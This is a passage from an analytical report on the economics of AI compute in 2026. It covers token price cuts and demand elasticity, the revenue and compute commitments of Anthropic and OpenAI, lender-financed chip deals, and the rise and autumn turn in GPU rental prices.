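OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) sorts its customers' accounts by behaviour and finds that agents' share of tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. In early January, agents were paying more per million tokens than people were ($1.00 against $0.82), and a month later they overtook people in total tokens. By November they were paying $0.12. Low prices therefore can't have started the growth in agents' use, though they surely helped it later.

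A sale in the summer of 2026 comes closer to an experiment. From 27 July to 14 August, two of OpenAI's new models, Luna and Terra, were half price on OpenRouter. Three days in, OpenAI also cut its list prices, which deepened the discounts to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. A third model, Sol, had come out on the same day and stayed at full price. The token counts below come from OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, and the elasticities allow for Sol's growth.

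| Model | Discount from 30 July | Daily tokens | Approximate spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8× | 1.4× | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6× | 2.2× | 1.8 |
| Sol | none | 1.1× | 1.1× | – |

These elasticities are too high for the market as a whole, because a discount on one model attracts customers from the others. About three-quarters of the market share that Luna and Terra gained came from other companies' models. But most of those companies also sold more tokens, so some of the extra use was new, though nobody can tell how much from the shares. Customers used 38% more of the two models in the six days after the sale than during it, while the lower list prices still applied, which fits the idea that demand takes time to respond.

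Demand's response to lower prices seems to have weakened since. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) cites a measure of elasticity on the platform that dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four weeks, token use rose 39% but spending didn't rise. The elasticity measure also mixes the effect of price with everything else that affects use, so the drop could mean that buyers care less about price or that fewer new uses emerged that autumn.

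### DeepSeek in January 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek had trained the model R1 was built on in about 2.8 million chip-hours, a tenth of what Llama 3 405B took, and put the cost of that run at $5.6 million. Many investors concluded that AI companies would need far fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which cut its market value by almost $600 billion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total demand for it.

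Chip purchases kept growing. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $35.6 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 to $51.2 billion in the quarter ending that October. A week after the crash, Alphabet announced about $75 billion in capital expenditure for 2025, and by the autumn it had raised that to more than $90 billion.

The investors had misread the $5.6 million, which covered one final training run and none of the experiments before it. R1 also wrote long reasoning, so customers who switched to it from an ordinary chatbot used more computation per answer. But the boom that followed doesn't prove Jevons right about AI, because companies had ordered many of those chips before they had heard of R1, and ChatGPT was gaining users quickly. Demand might have grown faster if nobody had learned to train so cheaply. The episode does show that a tenfold saving on a final run needn't visibly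 reduce chip sales.

### The price cuts of 2026

Prices fell much faster in the second half of 2026. When OpenAI announced its Luna model in June, it cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. On 30 July OpenAI cut these prices to 20 cents and $1.20 (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), the company attributed the cut to more efficient serving, but it was also under pressure from cheap Chinese models. Woolf notes that without the cut, Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

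OpenAI's reported gains of 20% and 15% would together lower the cost of a token by about 30%. The rest of the 80% price cut must have come from other savings or a thinner profit margin. To the extent that it came from a thinner margin, the cut raised demand for chips if customers used any more tokens in response, because each token still needed the same amount of computing.

A more dramatic claim circulated in November, that Anthropic's token prices had fallen by half since late August while rents for Nvidia's B200 chips had risen 48%. Parekh (2026) repeats it in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, and the Chinese finance blog 资本记事 (2026) says the token prices fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million. The blog takes the rents from an index by the firm Ornn but cites no source for the token prices.

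The starting price doesn't match Ramp's data. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that Ramp's customers were paying Anthropic about 90 cents in early September, 22% less than on 1 August. That implies a price of about $1.15 then, and a fall from $1.15 to 75 cents would be 35%, not half.

The general fall in token prices is well supported. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) cites two price indexes that had dropped by about half by October. The index from the data firm Silicon Data, which covers many models, had fallen 54% since May, and Ramp's, which covers OpenAI and Anthropic together, had fallen 48% since February. A second article by Phillips, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026), confirms that chip rents rose over the year while token prices fell, although rents had started to slip by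 November.

Falling token prices and rising rents don't prove that cheap tokens raise demand for chips, because these indexes are averages over whatever people buy. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that tokens from the best models cost about a hundred times as much as tokens from the cheapest, so the average price falls when customers switch to a cheaper new model, even if no company changes a price. In August alone, the most advanced models' share of use among Ramp's customers fell from about 53% to 45%. A new customer who starts with a cheap model also lowers the average, while adding to the volume.

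Caching has the same effect. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price and its share of the input rises from 50% to 95%, the average input price drops by almost three-quarters. But the customer may have moved from short chats to long agent sessions and be paying more in total. Chip rents also depend on how many chips the labs want for training and how many new ones arrive.

Measuring spending avoids some of these problems, and growth in spending did slow. In June, Fortune (2026) explained why companies' AI bills kept rising as tokens got cheaper. According to 资本记事, spending on tokens by Ramp's customers then rose 42% in July, 1.5% in August and September combined, and 1.65% in October. By mid-November, growth had picked up to 12% a month.

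OpenRouter's customers slowed at a different time from Ramp's. *AI需求分化* (赵, 2026) reports JPMorgan's finding that spending by OpenRouter's customers grew 28% in September, and OpenRouter says this spending began to lag behind usage only in October. If the whole market had stalled, both groups should have stalled together. Ramp's data also exclude purchases through cloud marketplaces and direct contracts with large companies, which account for nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, according to Tunguz.

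Chips could stay in use even if spending stalled. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that price cuts had reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. At the lower prices, its customers could have used more chips than before while paying the same.

### Whether buyers will have enough

A company that uses AI to read 10,000 invoices a month won't receive more invoices because tokens get cheaper. Its demand for tokens has zero price elasticity, so a fourfold efficiency gain cuts the compute it needs by three-quarters. If most work turns out to be like this, demand will saturate. People's limited attention also restricts how much AI output they can use, since somebody has to read the answers and check the code.

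The heaviest users may be nearing that point. The top 1% of Ramp's customers, which account for about 80% of the spending, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, and that a fairly cheap model now does much of the work. These companies have had the longest time to look for uses, so if they are running out, others may follow. But the heaviest users may just have learned to get the same work done for less money.

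Buyers who are content with last year's quality can use the whole efficiency gain to cut their spending. In May 2026 the best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored about the same on Epoch AI's capability index as GPT-5 had nine months earlier. Open models' share of the tokens on OpenRouter rose from 31% to 78% in a year. But so far the buyers who spend the most still want something better than last year's model. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter, and only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used open or Chinese models at all.

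Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, doubts that lower prices alone can generate enough revenue to pay for the data centres. He points out that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, but that prices have fallen almost as fast. This argument is about revenue, and it doesn't rule out new uses that customers would pay for at today's prices.

New uses matter more than an average elasticity suggests. Suppose half of all compute goes to fixed tasks, with an elasticity of zero, and half to uses with an elasticity of two. After a fourfold efficiency gain, the fixed tasks need only an eighth of the original total, while the other uses grow to twice the original total. Overall use more than doubles, and the fixed tasks now take up only 6% of it. Saturation in most of today's uses would therefore not bring demand down as long as some sizeable use kept expanding. Agents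 were that expanding use in 2026, but nobody can say in advance whether another will follow or what it will be.

Research at the labs is the other large use that customers' habits don't limit. With a fixed budget, a large lab has an elasticity of about one, as the new labs do, so it runs more experiments when they get cheaper. When OpenAI's restrictions on Astra freed chips in August, its researchers found other work for most of them, which suggests they weren't short of ideas. Efficiency won't reduce the number of chips the labs rent for research, which is half of their compute, unless the budget shrinks too.

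## Who pays for the compute

Customers pay AI labs for subscriptions and tokens, and the labs spend much of that money renting chips from cloud companies. When a lab spends more than it earns, its investors cover the difference. The cloud companies usually buy the chips long before most of the rent arrives, using their own profits or borrowed money. Today's chip sales therefore depend less on what customers spend now than on what cloud companies and lenders expect customers to spend over the next five to ten years.

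The table shows what Anthropic did with each $100 of revenue in two quarters of 2026. The data come from the company's filings, except the third-quarter compute figure of nearly $10 billion, which comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

| Per $100 of revenue | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $48 | $58 |
| All other operating costs | $44 | $45 |
| Operating result | $8 profit | $3 loss |

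About $12 of the other costs in the third quarter was a noncash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made a profit.

Only a small part of Anthropic's compute bill goes on serving customers. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the company spent $2.4 billion on that part in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, nearly seven times as much.

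### What the labs earn

Companies that grow this fast usually report *annualised revenue*, which is recent revenue extended over a full year. Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and had passed $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). It had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July (You and Bye, *An update on AI’s most important number*, 2026). The latest figure, for 31 October, is about $81 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic scales up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, using internal data that no outsider has verified. Actual revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, which fits a rate rising from $65 billion towards $81 billion.

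Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed, however. Quarterly revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Annualised revenue grew 25% between July and October, a pace that would multiply it by about 2.4 in a year. Mowshowitz attributes the weak third quarter partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', and thinks growth has probably picked up since.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was $13 billion in August 2025, passed $25 billion in February 2026 and was above $40 billion by August 2026. Its figures aren't quite comparable with Anthropic's, because when a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only the share it receives, while Anthropic counts the whole price.

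OpenAI depends more on its investors. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute alone in 2026, more than its annualised revenue in August. It also serves hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI's loss grew faster than its revenue in the second quarter, although sales growth picked up again in July.

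The two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Exponential View put the whole generative AI industry at about $175 billion in June, so most of the money customers pay for AI models goes to these two labs. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much as the two combined, according to Epoch AI.

You and Bye aren't sure the surge will last. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, then only threefold in 2024. Coding agents became good enough for everyday work in late 2025, and they may have caused a similar one-off jump. But even if models stopped improving, revenue would probably keep growing for a while as more people started using the existing ones.

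### What Anthropic has promised to pay

By November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute. The payments run until 2045, but half of them fall before the end of 2030.

| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
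| 2031 to 2045 | $449 billion | $30 billion |

If its revenue stayed at October's level, Anthropic could cover the first year, with only $10 billion left for everything else. In the second quarter, it earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute. To keep that ratio over the next three years, while paying $117 billion a year, it would need about $244 billion of annual revenue, three times the October figure. If revenue kept growing as fast as it did from July to October, it would reach that level in early 2028. If growth slowed to 50% a year, it would get there in the middle of 2029.

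EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026) reports a stricter calculation, by the Financial Times, of the revenue Anthropic would need to earn a 20% after-tax return on its commitments. The result, $602 billion, is more than seven times the October figure. It is presumably per year, since a total of $602 billion wouldn't cover the payments.

The headline total is only a rough measure of what Anthropic owes. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that an earlier filing gave a slightly lower total, of which $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights. That total also excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Some contracts are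 *take-or-pay*, which means Anthropic owes a minimum amount even if it leaves the chips idle.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic itself has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, little more than 1% of what it has since committed to spend. It now offers discounts to customers who sign for several years with a minimum spend. So far, few have wanted to use less. By the measure Rijo reports, customers spent about nine times as much in September as those same customers had a year earlier.

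Anthropic also has a large reserve. Mowshowitz reckons that investors had put in $141 billion by October and that it still had $131 billion of this. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that its share offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 per share. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the final price was about $83 and that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, while American share indexes were at their lowest in seven months. Investors were evidently still willing to buy Anthropic's shares while selling those of other companies.

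### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

Anthropic bought only $482 million of equipment and buildings in the first half of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Other companies had borrowed the money for most of the machines it uses. The best-documented case is the $50 billion programme of American data centres that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Its annualised revenue was then under $9 billion, so it couldn't have paid for them itself. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, about $35 billion for chips and $15 billion for buildings.

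AI XPV Platform, a company created for this one deal, borrows money to buy racks of Google TPUs with a capacity of more than 1 GW, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the racks if the payments stop. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, along with Blackstone and several banks. The lenders release the loan in about 16 instalments as the racks arrive, so little of it is ever outstanding without equipment to secure it.

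The $34.5 billion of debt has three parts.

| Part | Amount | Interest | Backed by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Sale proceeds would go first to the A1 and A2 lenders. If the racks sold for $20 billion with the full $34.5 billion outstanding, the A lenders would be $10 billion short, which Broadcom would pay, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the B lenders would share $2 billion, or 44% of what they were owed. Broadcom's total exposure is reportedly capped at $29 billion.

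Repaying $34.5 billion in equal instalments over five years, at an average interest rate of 6%, would take roughly $8 billion a year. That is nearly all of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but a tenth of its annualised revenue in October 2026.

The racks also need buildings, and five projects have borrowed $15.2 billion to construct them. Together, the buildings will have 1.43 GW of power for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the space to Anthropic.

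| Site | Developer | Capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

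Google is the guarantor here, as Broadcom is for the chips. The terms differ between sites. At Lake Mariner, if Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. In exchange, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf. The guarantee starts only when the lease does, so until then the lenders rely on TeraWulf's promise to finish the buildings.

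### What the interest rates say

The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, for debt on the same racks and the same lease. They have no guarantee from Broadcom, and they stand last in line. The difference gives a rough idea of how much they fear a default. If lenders cared only about their average return, they would accept both rates when

*(1 − p × l) × 1.085 = 1.0575*

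where *p* is the chance of a default in a given year and *l* is the share of the money that the B lenders would lose. This makes *p × l* about 2.5%. If a default would wipe them out, they are pricing in a 2.5% chance of one each year, or 12% over the five years of the lease. If they expected to recover half their money, the figures would be 5% a year and 23% over five years.

These probabilities are probably higher than the lenders' own estimates, because lenders also want extra interest for bearing risk. They still suggest that lenders have real doubts about whether Anthropic can keep paying until the early 2030s, though not that they expect it to fail. Lake Mariner's debt pays 7.75% even with Google's support, which Epoch AI thinks is partly because construction could be delayed and the guarantee is limited.

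Broadcom's support is valuable to Anthropic. Interest on the $24 billion A2 part would be up to $660 million a year higher at the B rate, and lenders might not have offered as much without a guarantee.

The racks give lenders only limited protection. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) discusses a $5 billion loan to xAI in 2025 that lets the lenders take over a cluster of 200,000 chips and rent it out if xAI defaults. McNulty points out that about 9% of such chips fail each year and that a cluster's value depends on the engineers who keep it running, who might leave. The price of used chips would also be lowest when the lenders needed to sell, because Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI had collapsed, and other companies would then have chips to sell too.

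### Ordering before anyone knows the demand

Data centres take years to plan and build, so labs have to order capacity for customers they don't have yet. A lab that orders too much pays for idle chips, and one that orders too little turns customers away or pays extra for short-term rentals. Anthropic paid extra for such rentals in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating margin, excluding share-based pay and the donation charge, fell from 19% to 15%, as Nolan reported.

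A lab loses more by ordering too few chips than by ordering too many. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute used to serve customers brought in about $6.80. At that ratio, a lab loses a dollar for each dollar's worth of chips that sit idle, but $5.80 of income after compute costs for each dollar's worth it needed and didn't order. It therefore pays to keep ordering until the chance that the last chip will be needed falls to 15%. A lab that reasoned this way would order much more than it expected to use, and in most years some of its chips would sit idle.

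The answer reverses if a lab can always rent extra chips short-term at 50% above the contract price. Each dollar of chips it failed to order then costs it only 50 cents extra, so it should stop ordering while there is still a two-in-three chance that it will need more. But such rentals exist only if somebody else has chips to spare, and in 2026 they were expensive. Ordering too much also costs a lab less than this calculation assumes, because its researchers can use the surplus chips for experiments.

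AI labs can each make sensible chip orders that together leave the industry with too many chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic each order enough to serve customers they are both trying to win, at least one of them will have more than it needs.

Errors in forecast growth also build up over time. When a lab orders chips for one growth rate and gets a lower one, the share of capacity without customers is

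*1 − (actual growth ÷ expected growth)^years*

The table shows the result for a lab that expects demand to grow 2.5-fold each year and orders enough chips to match. The last column shows how long demand would take to use all the chips the lab has after three years, if it ordered no more.

| Actual yearly growth | Spare after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fill them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
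| 2.25× | 10% | 19% | 27% | 5 months |
| 2× | 20% | 36% | 49% | 12 months |
| 1.5× | 40% | 64% | 78% | 45 months |

A lab whose demand doubles each year is growing very fast by ordinary standards, yet after three years half of its chips would have no customers. It could recover by ordering no chips for a year, which would be bearable for the lab but very painful for chip makers. If demand grew by only 50% a year, the lab would have to wait for most of a five-year lease, and the chips would be old before customers needed them.

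The same lab could also underestimate demand. If demand tripled each year, the lab could serve only 58% of it after three years.

In practice, labs can correct their orders every few months, so they would rarely follow a wrong forecast for three years. However, their contracts limit these changes. Tully found that Anthropic couldn't cancel 70% of the value of seven infrastructure deals worth $630 billion.

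### Whether the money will run out

Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a company with less than $9 billion of annualised revenue, and they arranged much of it before that revenue rose sharply. Some also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing, relying on Anthropic and the racks alone. Anthropic's revenue has since grown about ninefold, which should make larger loans easier to get. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the first of a series that could finance more than 20 GW for several labs through 2028.

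This is hard to dispute for Anthropic in 2027, because its revenue and reserve together come to several times the $70.7 billion due by September. But Anthropic is the fastest-growing borrower in the industry, and a loan that lenders approved isn't evidence about the borrowers they turned down.

Scaling up the guarantees could be difficult. If 20 GW cost as much per gigawatt as the first deal, the chips would need up to $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion of it to keep the same proportion. Lenders would then have to consider whether Broadcom itself could pay. A slump that stopped labs from paying their leases would also reduce Broadcom's chip sales, so the guarantees would come due when its own revenue was falling. Google is similarly exposed. It supplies the TPUs, guarantees the rent at the data centres and expects $121.3 billion from Anthropic for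 cloud services.

The guarantees therefore move the risk to stronger companies without reducing it. They work well if one lab fails while the others keep growing, since another lab could take over the racks, but they protect much less against a general fall in demand.

The strongest companies are also running out of spare cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at that rate. For example, if spending and cash flow both start at $100 billion, and spending then grows by 50% a year while cash flow grows by 20%, the shortfall is $30 billion in the first year and $81 billion in the second. These companies can borrow a great deal, so they may be able to keep expanding,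 but further growth would depend on lenders' confidence as well as their own profits.

That confidence weakened somewhat in the autumn. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reported that the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates and that investors were growing more sceptical about loans for AI chips and data centres. The scepticism matters more than the higher rates, because a rise from 6% to 8% adds only about 5.5% to each payment on a five-year loan repaid in equal instalments.

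A change in the share of chip costs that lenders cover would affect orders far more. A company with $1 billion of its own can buy $5 billion of chips if lenders cover 80% of the cost, but only $2 billion if they cover 50%. A drop from 80% to 50% would therefore cut its orders by 60%, even if every chip already had a customer waiting.

Tighter lending would affect some companies more than others. Anthropic could pay for more of its own equipment and has already started buying some chips itself. OpenAI would need new money from investors sooner, because its compute bill is larger than its revenue. Small cloud companies and new labs have the least money of their own, so they would probably have to cut their orders first.

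## What chip rental prices showed in 2026

Rents for AI chips rose steeply for most of 2026, then began to fall in October and November. Investors watch these rents for early signs that demand is weakening because they can change from week to week, whereas companies report revenue only every three months and data centre contracts run for years.

### How companies rent chips

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in the spring of 2026, divides the rental market by contract length. In the short-term market, customers rent chips by the hour or for up to three months. Customers decide when to stop renting on-demand chips, whereas the owner can take back interruptible or "spot" chips at short notice and normally charges less for them. Owners tend to keep on-demand prices the same for months and change them only when too many chips sit idle or none are left, so the price can stay flat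 while the chips sell out.

Smaller AI companies mostly sign contracts of one to three years. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year price the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because large buyers turn to this part of the market when they can't get enough chips elsewhere. The largest labs usually sign for four or five years. A typical deal covers 50 or 100 megawatts, which is roughly 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips.

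Prices can also depend on the size of the cluster. A company that runs a small model may need only one server with eight chips, but a lab may want 8,000 linked chips for training, which a thousand separate servers can't easily replace.

Chip renters usually pay a lower hourly rate if they commit for longer. In April, however, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a price curve from the data firm Silicon Data in which some long contracts cost more per hour than renting on demand. Some buyers were paying extra to be sure of having chips later.

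### Who measures the price

Buyers and sellers negotiate most chip rents privately, so every rent index depends on how its publisher collects prices. Ornn, which sells data on these rents, uses negotiated deals between data centres and their customers, according to BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market*. Other firms collect cloud companies' advertised prices.

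Advertised rental prices can differ widely from the prices customers actually pay. In mid-October, an index of completed deals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised figure came from only 36 listings.

An index can also stay flat during a shortage. The composite index in SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which gives extra weight to the largest clouds, put the H100 at $2.82 in January and $2.80 in March. Over the same period, the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range for one-year contracts rose from about $1.78 to $2.35, and on-demand H100s sold out.

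On 1 December, S&P Global, the financial data company whose Platts division sets reference prices for oil and gas, began publishing 16 daily chip prices. They cover on-demand and interruptible use of the H100, H200, B200 and B300, in dollars per chip-hour and per million output tokens, according to 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*. The series started too late to include the autumn turn in prices.

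### Why rents depend on supply as well

Suppose the number of chips that customers would rent at an unchanged price grows by a factor *d*, the number of chips available grows by a factor *s*, and the price elasticity of demand is *e*. The rent then changes by a factor of

*(d ÷ s)^(1/e)*

If demand grows by a factor of 2.5 in a year and supply by a factor of 2.9, rents fall by 14% at a price elasticity of 1 and by 26% at an elasticity of 0.5. In both cases, customers want far more chips than they did the year before. A fall in rents therefore shows only that supply has grown faster than demand.

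The short-term market exaggerates such changes because it is small. Suppose long contracts cover 95 of every 100 chips and the other five are rented by the hour. If companies with long contracts no longer need two of their chips and rent them out, total demand has fallen by only 2%, but short-term supply has grown by 40%. At an elasticity of 1, the hourly rent falls by 29%. The same effect pushes rents up sharply when large buyers take the last few spare chips.

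### The rise

In autumn 2025, many people expected rents for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to keep falling as its newer Blackwell chips arrived. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract had dropped to about $1.70 in October, but by March 2026 it had climbed almost 40%. SemiAnalysis found that half the companies it asked couldn't supply even 64 of the older chips, and customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

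Much of this came from demand, especially for coding agents and image and video generation. But supply also fell short of plans. Memory prices shot up in January, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some data-centre owners then delayed or abandoned projects, so chips they would have installed never reached the market.

Between January and late October, rental prices rose by about 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The figures come from Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The chart's heading was "GPUs, Still Not Obsolete".

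Ornn's data also show prices rising, but suggest a larger increase for the B200. Its index put the B200 at $2.31 in early March, $4.95 in mid-April and about $6 in late August. That is a rise of about 160% since March, compared with Sternstein's 120%. The two sources would agree only if the B200's price had fallen sharply between January and March, which is unlikely when the market was running out of chips. Sternstein's percentages may come from a different kind of contract.

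The H100 figure fits other evidence better. SemiAnalysis's one-year price was already 35% above its January level in April, so most of the H100's rise may have come in the spring, while rents for the H200 and B200 kept rising. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory, which long agent sessions need. That could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Ornn's H200 price in late November was more than twice the H100 price from October's index of deals, a surprisingly large gap for such similar chips. One of the two indices may be based on a few unusual deals.

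Advertised prices also rose most for new chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) compared 75 providers and found that the median hourly price for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. For chips released from 2020 to 2023, it rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The median for the newer chips somewhat overstates the increase, because expensive models such as the B300 were added to that group during the period.

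### The turn

The B300, the newest of the four chips that S&P tracks, was the first to fall in price on Ornn's index. The table takes Ornn's prices from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of an article by the Chinese news service Cailianshe. The peak prices are calculated from the percentages.

| Chip | Date of peak | Peak price per hour | Price on 23 November | Fall |
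|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | mid-October | about $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |
| H200 | 11 November | about $7.80 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | 8 November | about $9.95 | $9.07 | 9% |

Even after its fall, the B200 cost almost four times as much to rent as in early March. The decline also wasn't steady: in the week to 28 November, the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 and the H100 and H200 also rose, while the B300 fell another 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The record of declines is short for a market this volatile. The B300 had been falling for about six weeks by then, but the B200 and H200 had fallen for only about two before partly recovering.

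On 24 November, SemiAnalysis told its institutional clients that it saw signs of a broader cooling in rents for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 6% that day, and those of the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius fell 11%. News outlets in several countries soon repeated the details, all relying on this one report. SemiAnalysis also helps AI labs find chips to rent and arranges some deals itself, which gives it good information but also a business interest in the market.

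Its main example was SpaceX, which had cut its rate for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12. The old rate was higher than even the B300's peak on Ornn's index. The new one was close to the B300's market price, so the cut brought SpaceX roughly in line with the market, not below it.

SemiAnalysis also reported on Anthropic's lease of about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) says Anthropic won't renew the lease, while IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026) says only that it may not. SpaceX was already offering to rent the chips to other customers from early 2027, at about $5 an hour.

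At that price, the 50,000 chips would bring in about $180 million a month. Anthropic's monthly payment to SpaceX is due to rise from $1.25 billion in May to $3.1 billion in December, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity in their contract. The rent on the older chips Anthropic was giving up equals about 6% of that new bill, so the H200 lease on its own is poor evidence that Anthropic needs less compute.

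Anthropic's executives told financial analysts in November that the SpaceX deal wouldn't continue past the middle of 2027, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice after early 2027. At $10 to $12 an hour per chip, $3.1 billion a month would rent roughly 350,000 to 425,000 Blackwell chips. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find new tenants for all of them or use them itself. It might struggle to use some of the older chips itself. Constantin (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had rented out Colossus 1 after slow connections and mismatched chips made it hard to combine with its other data centres.

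Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said instead that Anthropic had told him it would very probably continue renting and wanted far more capacity, and that Google wanted more as well. Musk has a strong reason to describe demand as healthy, because Anthropic alone provided almost a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic's executives also had a reason to suggest that their expensive contract would end soon, since investors might then worry less about the cost of compute.

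More signs of surplus appeared in The Information over the following days. On 30 November, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" in the preceding weeks. On 3 December, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some AI startups seemed to have committed to more servers than they could use. This came from brokers, who know the market well but earn money when servers change hands.

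### What each explanation predicts

People have offered five main explanations for the fall. The table shows what we would expect to see if each were true, and the last row gives the reports from October and November.

| Explanation | Small and large clusters | Older and newer chips | Rents inside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker demand | Both fall | Both fall | Fall if demand weakened there too |
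| New chips due in 2027 | Both fall, mainly on contracts starting in 2027 | Older chips fall more | Little change, since US rules limit exports of the new chips |
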